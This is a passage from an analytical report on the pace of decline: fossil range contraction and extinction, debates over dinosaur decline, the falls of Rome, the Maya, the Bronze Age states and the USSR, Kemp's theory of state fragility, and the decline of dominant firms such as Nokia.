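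The third bias arises because collectors sampled more sites from some periods than from others. If they sample only ten sites, they will usually miss a genus that lives at 2% of sites. But if they do find it, it will occupy at least 10% of the sample, five times its true share. Genera known from a period with few sampled sites therefore look too widespread. Adjusting for this made little difference to the curve.

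With the corrections, the later analysis shows genera spreading gradually, staying widespread until the second-to-last interval, and then dropping abruptly in occupancy in the last one, instead of rising and falling symmetrically as they did without the corrections. Averaging tends to smooth out sudden changes, so the sharp final drop is better evidence about individual genera than the older studies' smooth decline was.

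However, "abrupt" here only means within a single interval, usually a geological stage of around five million years. The analysis also leaves out genera that died in mass extinctions, and most of those left after the second correction lived more than 400 million years ago.

The result also depends on how the researchers handle the data. Chupongstimun had already corrected for the first two biases in 2023 and reported almost the reverse: a fairly quick rise, a short plateau and a gradual decline towards extinction. The third correction can't easily explain the difference, because it hardly changed the later curve. The fossils give some support to a late and fairly sudden contraction, but the question isn't settled.

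The answer can also depend on what researchers measure. The marine genera lost species over the long term even though they remained widespread. Similarly, an empire might keep its borders for a century while its tax revenue collapses. In *What are patterns of rise and decline?*, Raulo, Rojas and colleagues (2023) compare curves of rise and decline in fields from biology to economics and warn that the choice of measure can reveal or hide important changes.

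### Whether shrinking is a useful warning

Even if many species shrink before they die out, shrinking may not help predict which ones will, because a shrinking species might recover and a stable one might be wiped out. Two recent studies tested whether knowing how much range a species or genus has lost improves predictions of extinction based on its present range alone.

In *Occupancy history influences extinction risk of fossil marine microplankton groups* (2025), Smith, Kocsis and Kiessling examined four groups of microscopic plankton over the past 66 million years. Plankton leave so many fossils that the researchers could divide the record into intervals as short as 100,000 years. For each species in each interval, they recorded its occupancy, how that had changed since the species last appeared in the record, and whether the species then disappeared for good.

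Species with a small range were more likely to disappear, and so were species whose range had recently shrunk. On average, the recent change in range accounted for 41% of the two measures' combined explanatory power. But even the best model explained only 15.5% of the variation in which species died out. Either other factors mostly determined a species' fate, or the fossils were too patchy to show the full effect of range.

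Shrinkage may be an even less useful warning than this suggests. Smith and colleagues measured the change up to and including the interval in which a species disappeared. A species that died out early in that interval would appear to have shrunk, just as a shop's annual sales would fall in the year it closed. Some of the decline may therefore reflect the extinction itself.

In *The Extinction Risk–Range Change Relationship*, Straube, Steinbauer and colleagues (2026) studied 1,215 genera of larger marine animals, including corals, sharks and marine mammals, over the past 23 million years. Genera that had lost more of their range were more likely to die out. But among genera with the same current range, the effect of past losses largely disappeared. A genus that had shrunk to a few coasts was in similar danger to one that had always lived on only a few.

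This is roughly what one would expect if ranges changed at random, since a species' next change would depend on the size of its present range and not on its earlier changes. Still, the model that predicted extinction best used both present range and recent loss, so past changes probably add some information. Raulo and colleagues mention studies of languages and animal species that identified a minimum size below which recovery is unlikely. If there is such a threshold, a decline matters chiefly because it brings a species closer to it, and a species that has lost 90% of a vast range may still be safely above it.

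### Dinosaurs before the asteroid

The fossil record can also make an extinction that struck many species at once look like a long decline. The last known fossil of a species is almost never its last living member, and the gap is usually longer for species that left few fossils. Paleontologists call this the Signor-Lipps effect. Suppose three species die out on the same day. One has left a fossil every 100,000 years on average, another every 500,000 years and the third every two million years. On average, their last fossils will predate the extinction by those same intervals, so the species will seem to have disappeared one after another over about two million years.

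Taken at face value, the fossil record of marine animal genera has considerable extinction in every geological stage. But incomplete sampling can make extinctions appear earlier than they happened. When Foote (2007) allowed for this in *Extinction and quiescence in marine animal genera*, he found periods of several million years with little or no extinction, separated by major extinction events.

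The fossil record can also suggest sudden extinctions that never happened. In recent sediments on Italy's Po plain, the last fossils of many mollusc species cluster at a few levels, as if the species had died out in waves, but all of them are still alive. The clusters formed because changes in sea level altered which animals lived there and how many of their shells survived.

Dinosaurs are the most famous test of these ideas. An asteroid about 10 kilometers wide struck Earth 66 million years ago, and all dinosaurs except birds died out. Researchers disagree about whether dinosaurs were already declining, and *Dinosaur diversification rates were not in decline prior to the K-Pg boundary* describes three views. Some researchers see little evidence of a worldwide decline. Others think that volcanic eruptions or other changes on Earth caused a decline over hundreds of thousands or several million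 years. In 2016, Sakamoto and colleagues proposed a much longer decline, in which new species had been forming more slowly for up to 35 million years before the extinction.

Condamine, Guinot and colleagues argue in *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* (2021) that dinosaurs declined for about ten million years before the impact. They used more than 1,600 fossils of 247 species from six families to estimate how fast species formed and died out, allowing for gaps in the fossil record. From about 76 million years ago, species died out faster than new ones formed. The number of horned dinosaur species fell from about 15 to two. They link the decline to a cooling climate and to the loss of plant-eating species, on which other dinosaurs depended.

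They also considered whether the Signor-Lipps effect could have produced this result. They estimate that an average species left about seven known fossils per million years in the last geological stage before the impact. If those fossils were spread evenly over time, a species' last fossil would be about 140,000 years older than its extinction on average, far too short a gap to create a false decline of ten million years. But the fossils are not spread evenly. Condamine and colleagues cite a study suggesting that the apparent decline in North America, where the record is best, could be due to poor sampling of the last stage. They reply that dinosaurs in the Old World also declined, though about four million years later.

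Other methods give different results. Simple counts of known species are high in the last two stages before the impact, and some researchers have inferred from them that the number of species was rising sharply. *How many dinosaur species were there?* allowed for uneven sampling and found that, for much of the record, the last two stages were no richer than earlier ones. Researchers have therefore read the dinosaur record as a rise, a level stretch or a decline, depending on how they corrected for missing fossils. *Mechanistic phylodynamic models do not provide conclusive evidence* (Allen, Volkova Oliveira and colleagues, 2024) used models that combine evolutionary trees with the history of how species form and die out, and found no conclusive evidence of a decline.

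Even if the decline was real, it doesn't explain when the dinosaurs disappeared. Condamine and colleagues estimate that the duck-billed dinosaurs had fallen from about 20 species to about 13 by the time of the impact. At that rate they would have lasted at least another ten million years.

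## How past states fell, from archaeology and written history

For a few well-studied states, excavations and written records show which institutions failed, in what order and how fast, while an empire's area on a map shows little about its treasury, army or court. But researchers who use archaeological and written evidence disagree about what a collapse is, and some include speed in the definition.

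### What counts as a collapse

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter defined collapse in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) as a "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity means roughly how many specialized parts a society has and how closely a center coordinates them. *Theories and Models* lists the usual signs of complexity, including social classes, specialized occupations, trade, public monuments and a single government over a large territory.

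*Introducing Collapse* (Middleton, 2017) sets out Tainter's conditions for collapse. A society must have been at its level of complexity, or moving towards it, for more than one or two generations, so the short-lived Carolingian Empire doesn't count. The loss of complexity must also take no more than a few decades. Tainter calls slower or milder losses "weakness and decline".

Collapses are fast by this definition, whatever happened in history. Ten invented states might lose the same amount of complexity over 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 90, 120, 200 and 300 years. If "a few decades" means up to 40 years, only five of them collapsed, and they took 21 years on average, compared with about 88 years for all ten. A study of collapses alone would leave out the five slower declines.

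Middleton, an archaeologist, is more concerned with what collapses. He follows the archaeologists George Cowgill and Norman Yoffee in separating a state from the civilization around it, meaning its language, literature and customs. States collapse, often fairly quickly, but civilizations gradually change. Mesopotamia fell to the Persians and then to the Macedonians, yet some people there may have kept writing in cuneiform until the third century CE. Tainter and Middleton could agree on every date in Mesopotamian history and still disagree about how long its end took, if one were timing a government and the other a culture.

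Other definitions change the timing again. The geographer Jared Diamond counts a drastic fall in population as a collapse, even if government survives. Karl Butzer and Georgina Endfield define collapse as a large-scale transformation and set no time limit. Middleton objects that this definition might include the founding of the Roman Empire or the extension of the vote to British women. UBC's *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* counts a society as collapsed when it can no longer meet the basic needs of most of its people. An empire could then break up without a collapse if its farmers still had enough to eat.

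Two of Tainter's main examples, the Western Roman Empire and the Classic Maya, took longer than a few decades to fall by most datings. They fit his definition only if we measure how long particular parts of them took to fall. For each case, the table therefore lists whose control the dates refer to and what they controlled. Several of the dates are disputed.

| Whose control | Weakening begins | Point of no return | Effective control ends | Formal end |
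|---|---|---|---|---|
| The western Roman court over its provinces | 376 to 406 | Between 439 and 468 | 460s | 476 or 480 |
| Maya kings over the southern lowlands | About 750 | Unknown | 761 to about 909, one kingdom at a time | About the same time |
| Hittite kings over Anatolia and northern Syria | Before 1200 BCE | Unknown | About 1200 to 1180 BCE | About the same time |
| The Soviet government over 15 republics | 1970s | Between 1990 and August 1991 | August to December 1991 | December 26, 1991 |

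### The Western Roman Empire

In 376, Goths fleeing the Huns crossed the Danube into the Roman Empire, and two years later they destroyed an eastern Roman army at Adrianople. Vandals, Alans and Suebi crossed the Rhine at the end of 406, and Roman government in Britain ended a few years later. These were serious losses, but the empire had survived worse in the third century, when breakaway regimes took Gaul, Britain, Spain and much of the East. The emperor Aurelian had recovered all of this territory by 274.

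The loss of North Africa was probably harder to survive. In 439 the Vandals captured Carthage, and with it the richest provinces that still paid taxes to the western court. Within about six years, the government of Valentinian III had introduced a new sales tax and admitted in a law that its revenue could not feed and clothe its soldiers. In 468 the eastern and western empires sent a large fleet to retake Africa, but the Vandals destroyed much of the fleet with fireships.

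Victory over the Vandals in 468 was possible, since an eastern army of only about 15,000 men conquered their kingdom in 533 and 534. But African taxes may no longer have been enough to save the western court, because other kings already held much of Gaul and Spain. The point of no return therefore lies between 439 and 468. By 468, the court controlled little outside Italy, and generals chose the emperors. In 476 an officer named Odoacer deposed the last emperor in Italy, Romulus Augustulus. Some historians instead date the end of the western empire to 480, when Julius Nepos, whom Constantinople still recognized as western emperor, died in exile.

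So in about 40 years, the state went from paying a large army to admitting that it couldn't. Cities and trade mostly declined more slowly. The city of Rome shrank from roughly a million people to 30,000, according to Kemp's *The rewards of ruin*, and many residents left after the state stopped handing out free grain. The archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins traced the decline through everyday goods such as pottery, coins and roof tiles. In Britain, most of these disappeared within a generation or so, but in Italy and Africa they became scarcer over two centuries or more. In the East, as the historian Bret Devereaux notes in his blog series *Collections* (2022), city life continued with far less interruption.

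People who lived through the fall of the western Roman empire disagreed about what was happening. When the Goths sacked Rome in 410, St Jerome wrote that the whole world had perished in one city. Seven years later, the Roman official Rutilius Namatianus wrote a poem expecting the city to recover, as it had from earlier defeats. The deposition of the emperor Romulus Augustulus in 476 seems to have caused little stir. The earliest surviving chronicle to describe it as the end of the western empire was written in Constantinople about 40 years later.

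Modern historians have also changed their minds about the fall of Rome. Much of the research of the past fifty years stressed continuity, especially in religion and culture, but according to the history magazine Origins, several popular books of the 2000s replied that Rome did fall to violent invaders. An essay in the New Statesman (2014) agrees that "transformation" is too mild a word, since the England of the monk Bede, around 700, was nothing like Roman Britain. But Britain is the best case for a sudden fall. *Demystifying Collapse* (Haldon, 2020) argues that the popular story treats many small regional changes as a single event.

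### The Classic Maya lowlands

The Classic Maya lived in dozens of rival kingdoms, never united under a single government, across the lowlands of what are now southern Mexico, Guatemala, Belize and western Honduras. Their kings put up stone monuments carved with calendar dates, so archaeologists can often tell to the day when a king last commissioned one. The last known royal date is 799 at Palenque, 822 at Copán, 869 at Tikal and 909 at Toniná.

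A single Maya court could end quickly. At Dos Pilas, around 761, people tore stones from the palaces to build defensive walls, and the dynasty disappeared soon afterwards. At Copán, sculptors began an altar for a new king in 822 and never finished it. But the last monument at Toniná was made well over a century after Dos Pilas fell, and the kings of Tikal had decades to watch their neighbors fall. We don't know whether they drew any conclusions, because royal inscriptions record accessions, wars and rituals but not worries about the future.

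Accounts of how long the Maya collapse took differ by centuries. Middleton describes a radio news report that dated the collapse to about 900 CE and attributed it to a moderate drought, although the underlying study described a complex process lasting two centuries. UBC puts a "dramatic end" between 900 and 1000. In a 2019 Aeon essay, Kemp dates the collapse from 750 to 1050 and calls it gradual. Mortality rose by 10% to 15% and people abandoned some cities, but other cities flourished. The Maya kept writing, trading and living in towns until after the Spanish arrived in the 1500s, and millions of people still speak Mayan languages.

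The drought study used samples from three places in northern Yucatán, but changes in rainfall can differ even between neighboring areas. Middleton's earlier paper *Nothing Lasts Forever* argues that the current emphasis on climate and environmental damage hides the social processes central to a collapse. A drought could explain why many kingdoms were under strain in the same century, but not why one dynasty fell two generations before another.

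### The eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BCE

Egypt, the Hittite Empire in Anatolia, the palaces of Greece and trading cities such as Ugarit, on the Syrian coast, exchanged metals, grain, luxury goods and letters before 1200 BCE. Over the next few decades, fires destroyed the palaces at Mycenae, Tiryns and Pylos, attackers destroyed Ugarit, and the Hittites left their capital, Hattusa. In about 1177, Egypt fought off an attack by groups that historians call the Sea Peoples. But it lost its possessions in Canaan over the following decades, and the New Kingdom ended around 1070, more than a century after the palaces burned.

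There were signs of trouble. Shortly before 1200 BC, the pharaoh Merneptah recorded that he had sent grain to keep the Hittites alive. A letter from the last king of Ugarit reports that enemy ships had burned some of his towns while his soldiers were in Hittite territory and his own ships were off the coast of Anatolia. He understood the danger, but apparently too late to act. Clay tablets from Pylos list men posted to watch the coast. Some scholars think the rulers there expected an attack, while others think these were routine patrols.

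In Greece, the palace bureaucracy ended abruptly, and so did Linear B, the script its scribes used. But people rebuilt the town at Tiryns after the fire, and potters went on working in the Mycenaean tradition for over a century. Kemp cites estimates that the population fell by 40% to 60% across Greece and by up to 75% in Babylonia, but he considers them uncertain and probably exaggerated.

The states may have fallen close together because they depended on one another. Middleton explains that a ruler who keeps his followers loyal with what he earns from trade with a foreign court may fall if that court stops buying. Kemp's Aeon essay cites the archaeologist Eric Cline's view that these connections made the region prosperous but also meant that earthquakes, war, climate change and revolts together could bring down one state after another. Middleton cautions that it is hard to measure how much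 ancient states depended on each other. If the connections were strong, a government could have looked healthy until a partner failed, and would then have had very little time to respond.

### The Soviet Union, 1985 to 1991

When Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, economic growth had been slowing since the 1970s. The next year oil prices fell sharply, which cut the foreign earnings that paid for imported grain. Gorbachev loosened censorship and central planning and allowed contested elections, hoping to revive the system.

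The republics then began to take over the center's powers. In November 1988 Estonia declared that its own laws took precedence over Soviet ones. In March 1990 the Communist Party gave up its legal monopoly on power, and Lithuania declared independence. Russia, by far the largest republic, declared its laws supreme that June. In 1991 republics withheld taxes they owed to the central government.

Communist hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991 and gave up after three days. Ukrainians voted for independence on December 1. A week later, the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus announced that the Soviet Union no longer existed. Gorbachev resigned on December 25, and a chamber of the Soviet parliament dissolved the union the next day.

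The Soviet collapse is far better documented than the other cases, but its point of no return is still debatable. In March 1991, 76% of voters in a referendum supported keeping a reformed union, though six republics refused to hold the vote. A treaty for a looser union was due to be signed on August 20, the day after the coup began. This suggests that some form of union could still have been saved as late as August. But the central government had a rival in Moscow from the summer of 1990, when Russia's parliament began to contradict its orders, and it is hard to see how Gorbachev could have reversed that without force. If the union could still have been saved until August 1991, effective control ended within about four months of the point of no return. If it was already past saving in the summer of 1990, the gap was about 14 to 18 months.

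Diamond uses the Soviet Union as his model of a sudden collapse. The union and its treasury disappeared quickly, but the governments of the 15 republics stayed in place, with the same borders and many of the same officials. Cowgill has argued that the breakup of a large state into self-governing parts shouldn't be called a collapse if the parts remain as complex as before.

A few people had expected the Soviet Union to collapse. The dissident Andrei Amalrik asked in the title of a 1969 essay whether it would survive until 1984, though he thought a war with China would destroy it. The collapse surprised most Western specialists. The anthropologist Alexei Yurchak found that many Soviet citizens had thought the system would last forever but were not surprised when it ended.

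### Luke Kemp's account of why states are fragile

In all four cases, governments fell much faster than the populations and cultures around them changed. Luke Kemp, who compiled the MOROS list of states, offers a general explanation for why powerful governments are fragile in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), and argues that their subjects often gain when these governments fall.

Kemp calls states "Goliaths" because they are large, violent and easier to topple than they look. In *Humanity's Endgame*, a profile of Kemp, Wismayer describes the three conditions that Kemp thinks allow states to form. Rulers need "lootable resources", such as grain, that they can see, store and take. They need weapons that a few people can monopolize, as Bronze Age elites could because metal was scarce and hard to work. And they need "caged land", which their subjects can't easily leave.

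The same arrangement then weakens the state. Its elites compete for status, extract more from everyone else and capture public institutions for private ends. Eventually there is a drought, an epidemic, an invasion or a rebellion, and the rulers handle it badly because they care most about keeping power. The book argues, according to its Irish Times review, that disillusioned citizens can't unite to overcome the threat.

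Kemp reports that signs of inequality, such as larger differences between houses and richer elite graves, increased before almost every collapse he examined. At Çatalhöyük, a settlement in Turkey founded about 9,000 years ago, houses were similar in size for roughly a thousand years. Economists estimate that inequality then doubled within three centuries. The settlement was empty a few centuries later. Teotihuacan, in Mexico, burned in an uprising or a fight between elites. Kemp thinks the slow abandonment of Çatalhöyük and the burning of Teotihuacan had the same underlying causes.

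That would make inequality a poor guide to timing. If a state can last for centuries after inequality doubles, its ruler could not tell from the doubling whether he had ten years left or three hundred. Kemp cites a review of 28 premodern states, which on average were more than three-quarters of the way to the greatest inequality possible, where one person owns everything beyond bare subsistence. If nearly all states were that unequal, inequality also can't explain why one fell in a particular century and another survived it. *Theories and Models* makes the same objection to all theories based on class conflict, because such conflict is present for most of a society's history.

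### Who loses and who gains

Kemp argues that when a state falls, the main losers are the elites, who lose their offices, palaces and tax income. Without tax collectors, farmers can keep more of their grain and grow a wider range of food. People who leave crowded cities catch fewer diseases, and where the population has fallen, workers can bargain for better pay.

Kemp relies heavily on skeletons, because children who eat well and are seldom ill tend to become taller adults. Mycenaean kings were about six centimeters taller than their peasants, and after the palaces fell, men's heights rose across the eastern Mediterranean. Under the Roman Empire, people in Italy were eight centimeters shorter than they would have been if heights had kept rising as before. After the empire fell, people across continental Europe grew taller and had fewer cavities. Kemp also cites Somalia, where maternal mortality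 dropped by 30% and extreme poverty by 20% in the decade after the government fell in 1991, a greater improvement than in its more stable neighbors.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The eight-centimeter figure comes from comparing Roman heights with a trend that might have stopped anyway. Disease spreads easily in a crowded empire with busy trade routes, so infection may have stunted Romans more than exploitation did. Kemp also counts opposite results as support. He takes both the increase in women's heights after the Bronze Age collapse and the decrease after the Black Death as signs of better lives, explaining the decrease by arguing that well-fed girls mature earlier and stop growing sooner. Skeletons of the survivors' children also can't show how many people died during the collapse.

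The Soviet collapse is a counterexample. Between 1991 and 1994 life expectancy for Russian men fell by about six years, and the economy shrank for most of the decade. This is consistent with Kemp's "Somalia-Denmark rule", which holds that the more a state does for its citizens, and the more they rely on it, the worse its collapse will be.

### Why Kemp expects the next collapse to be worse

The same rule is one of Kemp's reasons for fearing a modern collapse. In his Aeon essay, he points out that a power cut would hardly have affected New York in 1877, but a blackout in July 1977 led to arson and looting in which 550 police officers were injured. People have also lost the skills to live without industry. Wismayer reports that Kemp compares modern society to a ladder whose rungs have gone, so the higher we climb, the further we would fall.

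Weapons are also more dangerous now. The Soviet Union had 39,000 nuclear weapons when it fell, and 1.5 million kilograms of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, some of which nobody has accounted for. Finally, modern economies are so closely connected that failures could spread quickly from one to another. Kemp's publisher, Penguin, says the next collapse will probably be "global, swift and irreversible". In the book, Kemp puts the chance of a global collapse before 2100 at 20% to 50%.

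Kemp's reasons are plausible, but they are about how modern societies work and don't follow from his data on 300 or so states. The blackout is also an odd example for him to use, because he argues in *The rewards of ruin* that people usually respond to disasters with generosity and ingenuity. Stephen Riggins, who reviewed the book for Peace Magazine (2026), notices that Kemp calls the modern world an intensification of the past, which would make history a good guide, but contradicts this elsewhere.

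### Doubts about general theories of collapse

Riggins, an emeritus professor, also doubts that one theory can explain both fast and slow disintegration. Rapid collapses of whole societies are rare, he says, and may need their own explanation. An Irish Times reviewer found the book impressive but "a little too sure of itself".

Middleton objects to the lists of cases that such theories rest on. These lists commonly group the Roman Empire, a single state, with the Maya, who had dozens of states, and the Norse settlements in Greenland, which were two small outposts of a society that survived elsewhere. The breakup of an empire, the desertion of a region and the death of a colony may have little in common beyond being called collapses, so an average speed calculated from all three wouldn't describe any of them.

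Specialists may disagree even about a single case. China's Western Zhou dynasty fell in 771 BCE, after a military defeat. The historian Li Feng blames the last king's strategy and thinks the dynasty could have lasted longer without it, but he also thinks the defeat resulted from a long weakening. Edward Shaughnessy, another historian of the period, doubts there was an unbroken series of crises and thinks 771 would have seemed much like the years before and after it. Historians who know that a state fell will look for signs of decline and usually find some, because surviving states also had droughts, revolts and bad kings.

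In *Remember David*, a largely sympathetic review, the farming writer Smaje (2026) doubts Kemp's claim that grain mattered so much because it was easy to tax. States have long taxed land and people without needing to see the harvest. He thinks grain mattered more for feeding dense populations. He also thinks Kemp reduces politics almost entirely to rational calculation, treating rulers as bandits and subjects as people looking for a way out.

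### How the records distort speed

Most surviving texts about collapses come from people who worked for rulers. The *Admonitions of Ipuwer* describes the end of Egypt's Old Kingdom, around 2181 BCE, as a time of chaos, and a governor named Ankhtifi claimed in his tomb inscriptions that starving people ate their own children. But archaeologists have found no sign of mass death, and ordinary people's graves became richer. Kemp points out that scribes wrote the *Admonitions* for later pharaohs, who looked better if life without a pharaoh had been terrible. Ankhtifi wanted credit for leading his province through a crisis.

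While a state still stands, its official texts tend to hide its weakness. Ramesses II covered up his mistakes at the battle of Kadesh in 1274 BCE. When Egypt and the Hittites made peace 15 years later, each side's copy of the treaty said that the other had begged for it. Successors, by contrast, exaggerated the disaster that followed. Anyone who reads the two kinds of text in sequence will therefore see a strong state that fell without warning, even if it had been declining for a century.

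Falling population figures can mislead in a similar way. Chinese officials counted far fewer people after the An Lushan rebellion of 755 to 763 CE than before it, and one estimate used the difference to put the dead at 36 million. Its author later cut this to 13 million, because a government in the middle of a civil war can't count everyone. Syria's civil war killed about 656,500 people and displaced around 14 million, but an archaeologist who found only the empty houses might conclude that most of the inhabitants had died suddenly. At the height of the Roman Empire, about 90% of people lived in the countryside, where they left few traces, so townspeople who became farmers can seem to vanish.

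Ruins also preserve sudden events better than slow ones. The scribes at Pylos wrote on unbaked clay, which would normally have crumbled or been reused. The tablets survive because the fire that destroyed the palace baked them. They show officials counting sheep and assigning bronze in the palace's last months, but no comparable records survive from fifty years earlier to show whether its income had been shrinking.

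Dating methods can make separate events look simultaneous. Archaeologists date many Bronze Age ruins by the style of the pottery in them, and a style could last for a generation or more. If five palaces burned ten years apart, between 1220 and 1180 BCE, all five might contain the same kind of pots and appear to have fallen at the same time. Errors in radiocarbon dates can do the opposite and make a single event look spread over several decades. The same imprecision makes it hard to tell whether a drought came before or after a collapse.

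Estimates of how quickly Copán collapsed differ several-fold depending on the dating method. David Webster and AnnCorinne Freter dated obsidian tools by the thin layer of water-bearing glass that slowly forms on their surface. They concluded that farmers stayed in the valley for about four centuries after the last king, in gradually falling numbers. Other archaeologists consider the method unreliable and think most people left much sooner.

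## How dominant firms lose their position

Companies leave much better records than Maya kingdoms did. A listed company publishes its sales, profits and debts every year, so researchers can measure how fast it declined and whether it shrank before it ended. They can also compare it with similar companies that survived. The half-life of about ten years for listed companies may not apply to the few that dominate their industries, which are the closest business parallel to a ruling power.

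### The giants of 1912

In *Die Überlebenschancen der Großen*, Hannah (1998) followed the world's 100 largest mining and manufacturing companies of 1912, ranked by stock market value, until 1995. By then 48 had disappeared as independent companies. Only 28 were both independent and larger than in 1912, after allowing for the general rise in American share prices, and 21 were still among the 100 largest.

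A quarter of the companies had disappeared after 33 years. At the same rate, 51 or 52 would have disappeared by 1995, close to the 48 that did. The implied half-life is about 80 years, far longer than for listed companies in general. Part of the difference comes from how Hannah counted survivors. He included Bayer, for example, although it spent about 25 years inside the chemical combine IG Farben. The companies were also already well established. They had been joint-stock companies for 32 years on average and had survived a wave of mergers around 1900 that badly weakened many other giants. Hannah expects that a list drawn up in 1900 would have shown more failures.

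Many of the giants shrank long before they disappeared, or shrank without disappearing. US Steel was the largest of them in 1912, with 221,025 workers. If its value had kept pace with share prices, it would have been worth about $90 billion in 1995. Instead it was worth $8.7 billion, even though it had since bought a large oil company. The companies that disappeared had lost about 40% of their 1912 value, on average, by their last valuation. The true loss was probably greater, because buyers usually pay more than the market price for a company in decline.

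In an earlier account of the same companies, *La evolución de las grandes empresas en el siglo XX* (1996), Hannah says that most of those that disappeared closed and sold their assets, broke up, or were sold for a trivial sum, as the railcar maker Pullman was. The economist John Kay uses Hannah's data in *Never has the cult of gigantism gone so far*, but says that great corporations rarely go bust and usually end when a livelier company buys them after years of attrition. The whisky producer Distillers, for example, declined for sixty years before Guinness bought it in 1986. The two accounts differ partly over whether a cheap sale counts as a failure.

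A shrinking company hasn't necessarily lost control. The economist George Stigler suggested that a dominant firm may do best for its shareholders by charging high prices and letting rivals slowly take its customers. In that case the managers would be choosing the decline. But in the histories of the declining companies, Hannah found managers reacting in confusion, and some who seemed to use dividends to hide how weak their companies had become.

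### Turnover on other lists

More recent lists show similar turnover. *Superstar Firms Through the Generations* (Ma, Pugsley and colleagues, 2025) found that 21% of the largest American industrial companies of 1955 were still on *Fortune* magazine's list of large companies in 2018. Another 21% survived only as part of a company that had bought them. Companies founded between 1880 and 1920 were the dominant generation in 1917, 1955 and 2018, even though most of that generation's leading companies lost their position. Of the 388 industrial companies on the 2018 list, 137 came from that generation, but only 50 of those had been in the top 388 in 1955.

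Size can also be measured by number of employees. Gospel and Fiedler's *The long-run dynamics of big firms* found that, of the 100 largest employers in five rich countries in about 1907, only 11 were still in the top 100 in 2002. Seven of those 11 were state-owned railways and post offices, which had faced little competition. Another 25 of the original 100 survived as smaller independent firms.

Faccio and McConnell (2020), in *Impediments to the Schumpeterian Process in the Replacement of Large Firms*, took the 20 largest firms in each of dozens of countries and checked which were still in their country's top 20 in 2018. The share was 13.6% for firms in the top 20 in about 1910, 25% for those in 1980 and 43.8% for those in 2000. These shares imply that about 1.8% of the remaining firms dropped out each year after 1910, 3.6% after 1980 and 4.5% after 2000. Large firms may be losing their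 positions faster than they used to, but survivorship bias could produce the same pattern, because any list loses its weakest firms early, which raises the average rate over shorter periods.

Political connections mattered much more than innovation in helping firms stay dominant. If a firm had a politician among its directors or officers around 1910, its chance of still being in the top 20 a century later rose by 11.5 percentage points. The effect was stronger where governments restricted foreign trade and investment, which suggests that some firms kept their position because rivals couldn't enter the market.

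### The years before bankruptcy

Long-run lists show how many firms fell, while studies of bankruptcy examine the last phase. *The Aftermath of Organizational Decline* (D'Aveni, 1989) compared 49 bankrupt firms with matched survivors over five years and found different patterns of decline. In a sudden decline, the firm's accounts look healthy until shortly before bankruptcy. In a gradual decline, they get worse year by year. In a lingering decline, which later writers call chronic, the firm is already in poor condition years before bankruptcy but keeps operating.

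A firm that declines slowly may pass the point of no return long before it goes bankrupt. In that case, the date of bankruptcy depends mostly on how long its creditors are willing to wait.

Gradual decline seems to be the most common pattern, at least among smaller firms. *Failure processes of old manufacturing firms in different European countries* (Lukason and Laitinen, 2016) describes an earlier study of 558 bankrupt European firms, in which 62% failed gradually, 23% suddenly and 15% after chronic weakness. The gradual share ranged from 44% to 82% depending on the country. The paper finds only two distinguishable patterns, quick and gradual, in its own sample of 1,235 manufacturers, which were all at least ten years old and mostly very small. The studies rely on annual accounts, so a "sudden" failure may have taken most of a year.

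Sales can be a poor warning of failure. *Business Failure Pathways* (1996) compared 73 American firms that went bankrupt between 1980 and 1986 with 73 that didn't, and found four routes to failure. Debts grew faster than assets on all four routes, but sales were still rising on some. Firms that borrowed heavily to force growth ran a high risk of failing, even in growing industries.

Probst and Raisch argue in *Organizational crisis* that large companies often collapse at the height of their success. They studied the 100 largest corporate crises of a five-year period and found that most of the companies had grown and changed too quickly, often under overly powerful managers. But they counted a dramatic fall in market value as a crisis, and only a company that investors valued highly can lose a great deal of value. A list of the largest crises will therefore include many companies that fell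 from a peak, even if most companies decline from much lower down.

### What matched pairs can show about cause

A decline might speed up because the people who should be stopping it leave or perform worse. *Top Team Deterioration as Part of the Downward Spiral* (Hambrick and D'Aveni, 1992) compared the senior managers of 57 large companies that went bankrupt with those of 57 similar companies that survived. The failing companies' top teams differed from the survivors' on several measures, and the gap widened at an increasing rate over the five years before bankruptcy.

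They propose that weak management and company decline make each other worse. A weak management team makes strategic errors and worries lenders, suppliers and customers. As the company declines, good managers leave, others take the blame and lose their jobs, and the company can't afford strong replacements. This is a small example of a disempowerment spiral, in which a threat weakens the ability to respond to it.

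Matching helps rule out some other explanations. If both companies in a pair are in the same industry and go through the same recession, the recession alone can't explain why only one failed. But the two may differ in ways that nobody measured, such as an old lawsuit or a bad factory site. Managers may also leave because they see trouble coming that isn't yet in the accounts, so departures that precede bad results didn't necessarily cause them. Hambrick and D'Aveni describe their test of causality as limited. The widening gap is also an average, so a few teams that deteriorated sharply in the final year could account for much of the acceleration.

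A matched study also can't show how likely a company with a deteriorating top team is to go bankrupt. Suppose 20 of 1,000 large companies go bankrupt within five years, and the top team deteriorates in 70% of those companies but in only 20% of the survivors. A study that matches each bankrupt company with one survivor will find about 14 deteriorating teams among the bankrupt companies and four among the survivors, so 78% of the companies with deteriorating teams in its sample will have gone bankrupt. But in the whole group, 196 of the 980 survivors also have deteriorating teams, so only 14 of the 210 companies with such teams, or about 7%, go bankrupt.

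### Nokia's phones

In 2007 the Finnish company Nokia sold nearly 40% of the world's mobile phones and about half of all smartphones. Apple released the iPhone that June, and the first phone with Google's Android software followed in 2008. The table shows how Nokia's sales changed, with market shares based on industry estimates.

| Year | All phones sold (millions) | Smartphones sold (millions) | Approximate share of smartphone sales |
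|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 437 | 60 | 49% |
| 2008 | 468 | 61 | 44% |
| 2009 | 432 | 68 | 39% |
| 2010 | 453 | 100 | 33% |
| 2011 | 417 | 77 | 16% |
| 2012 | 336 | 35 | 5% |

Nokia sold about two-thirds more smartphones in 2010 than in 2007, but its market share fell because the whole market grew by about 150%. A manager who watched only the number of smartphones sold would have seen no problem until 2011, when sales began to fall, dropping by almost two-thirds in two years.

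Bad news was also slow to reach Nokia's senior managers. The management researchers Timo Vuori and Quy Huy interviewed dozens of the company's managers and engineers and found that middle managers were afraid to tell their superiors how far the software had fallen behind.

In February 2011 Nokia's new chief executive, Stephen Elop, told employees that they were standing on a "burning platform". Days later he announced that the company would replace its Symbian software with Microsoft's Windows Phone. The first phones with the new software didn't reach shops until November, so Nokia spent nine months trying to sell smartphones it had publicly given up on. In September 2013 it agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft for about €5.4 billion, and the sale closed in April 2014.

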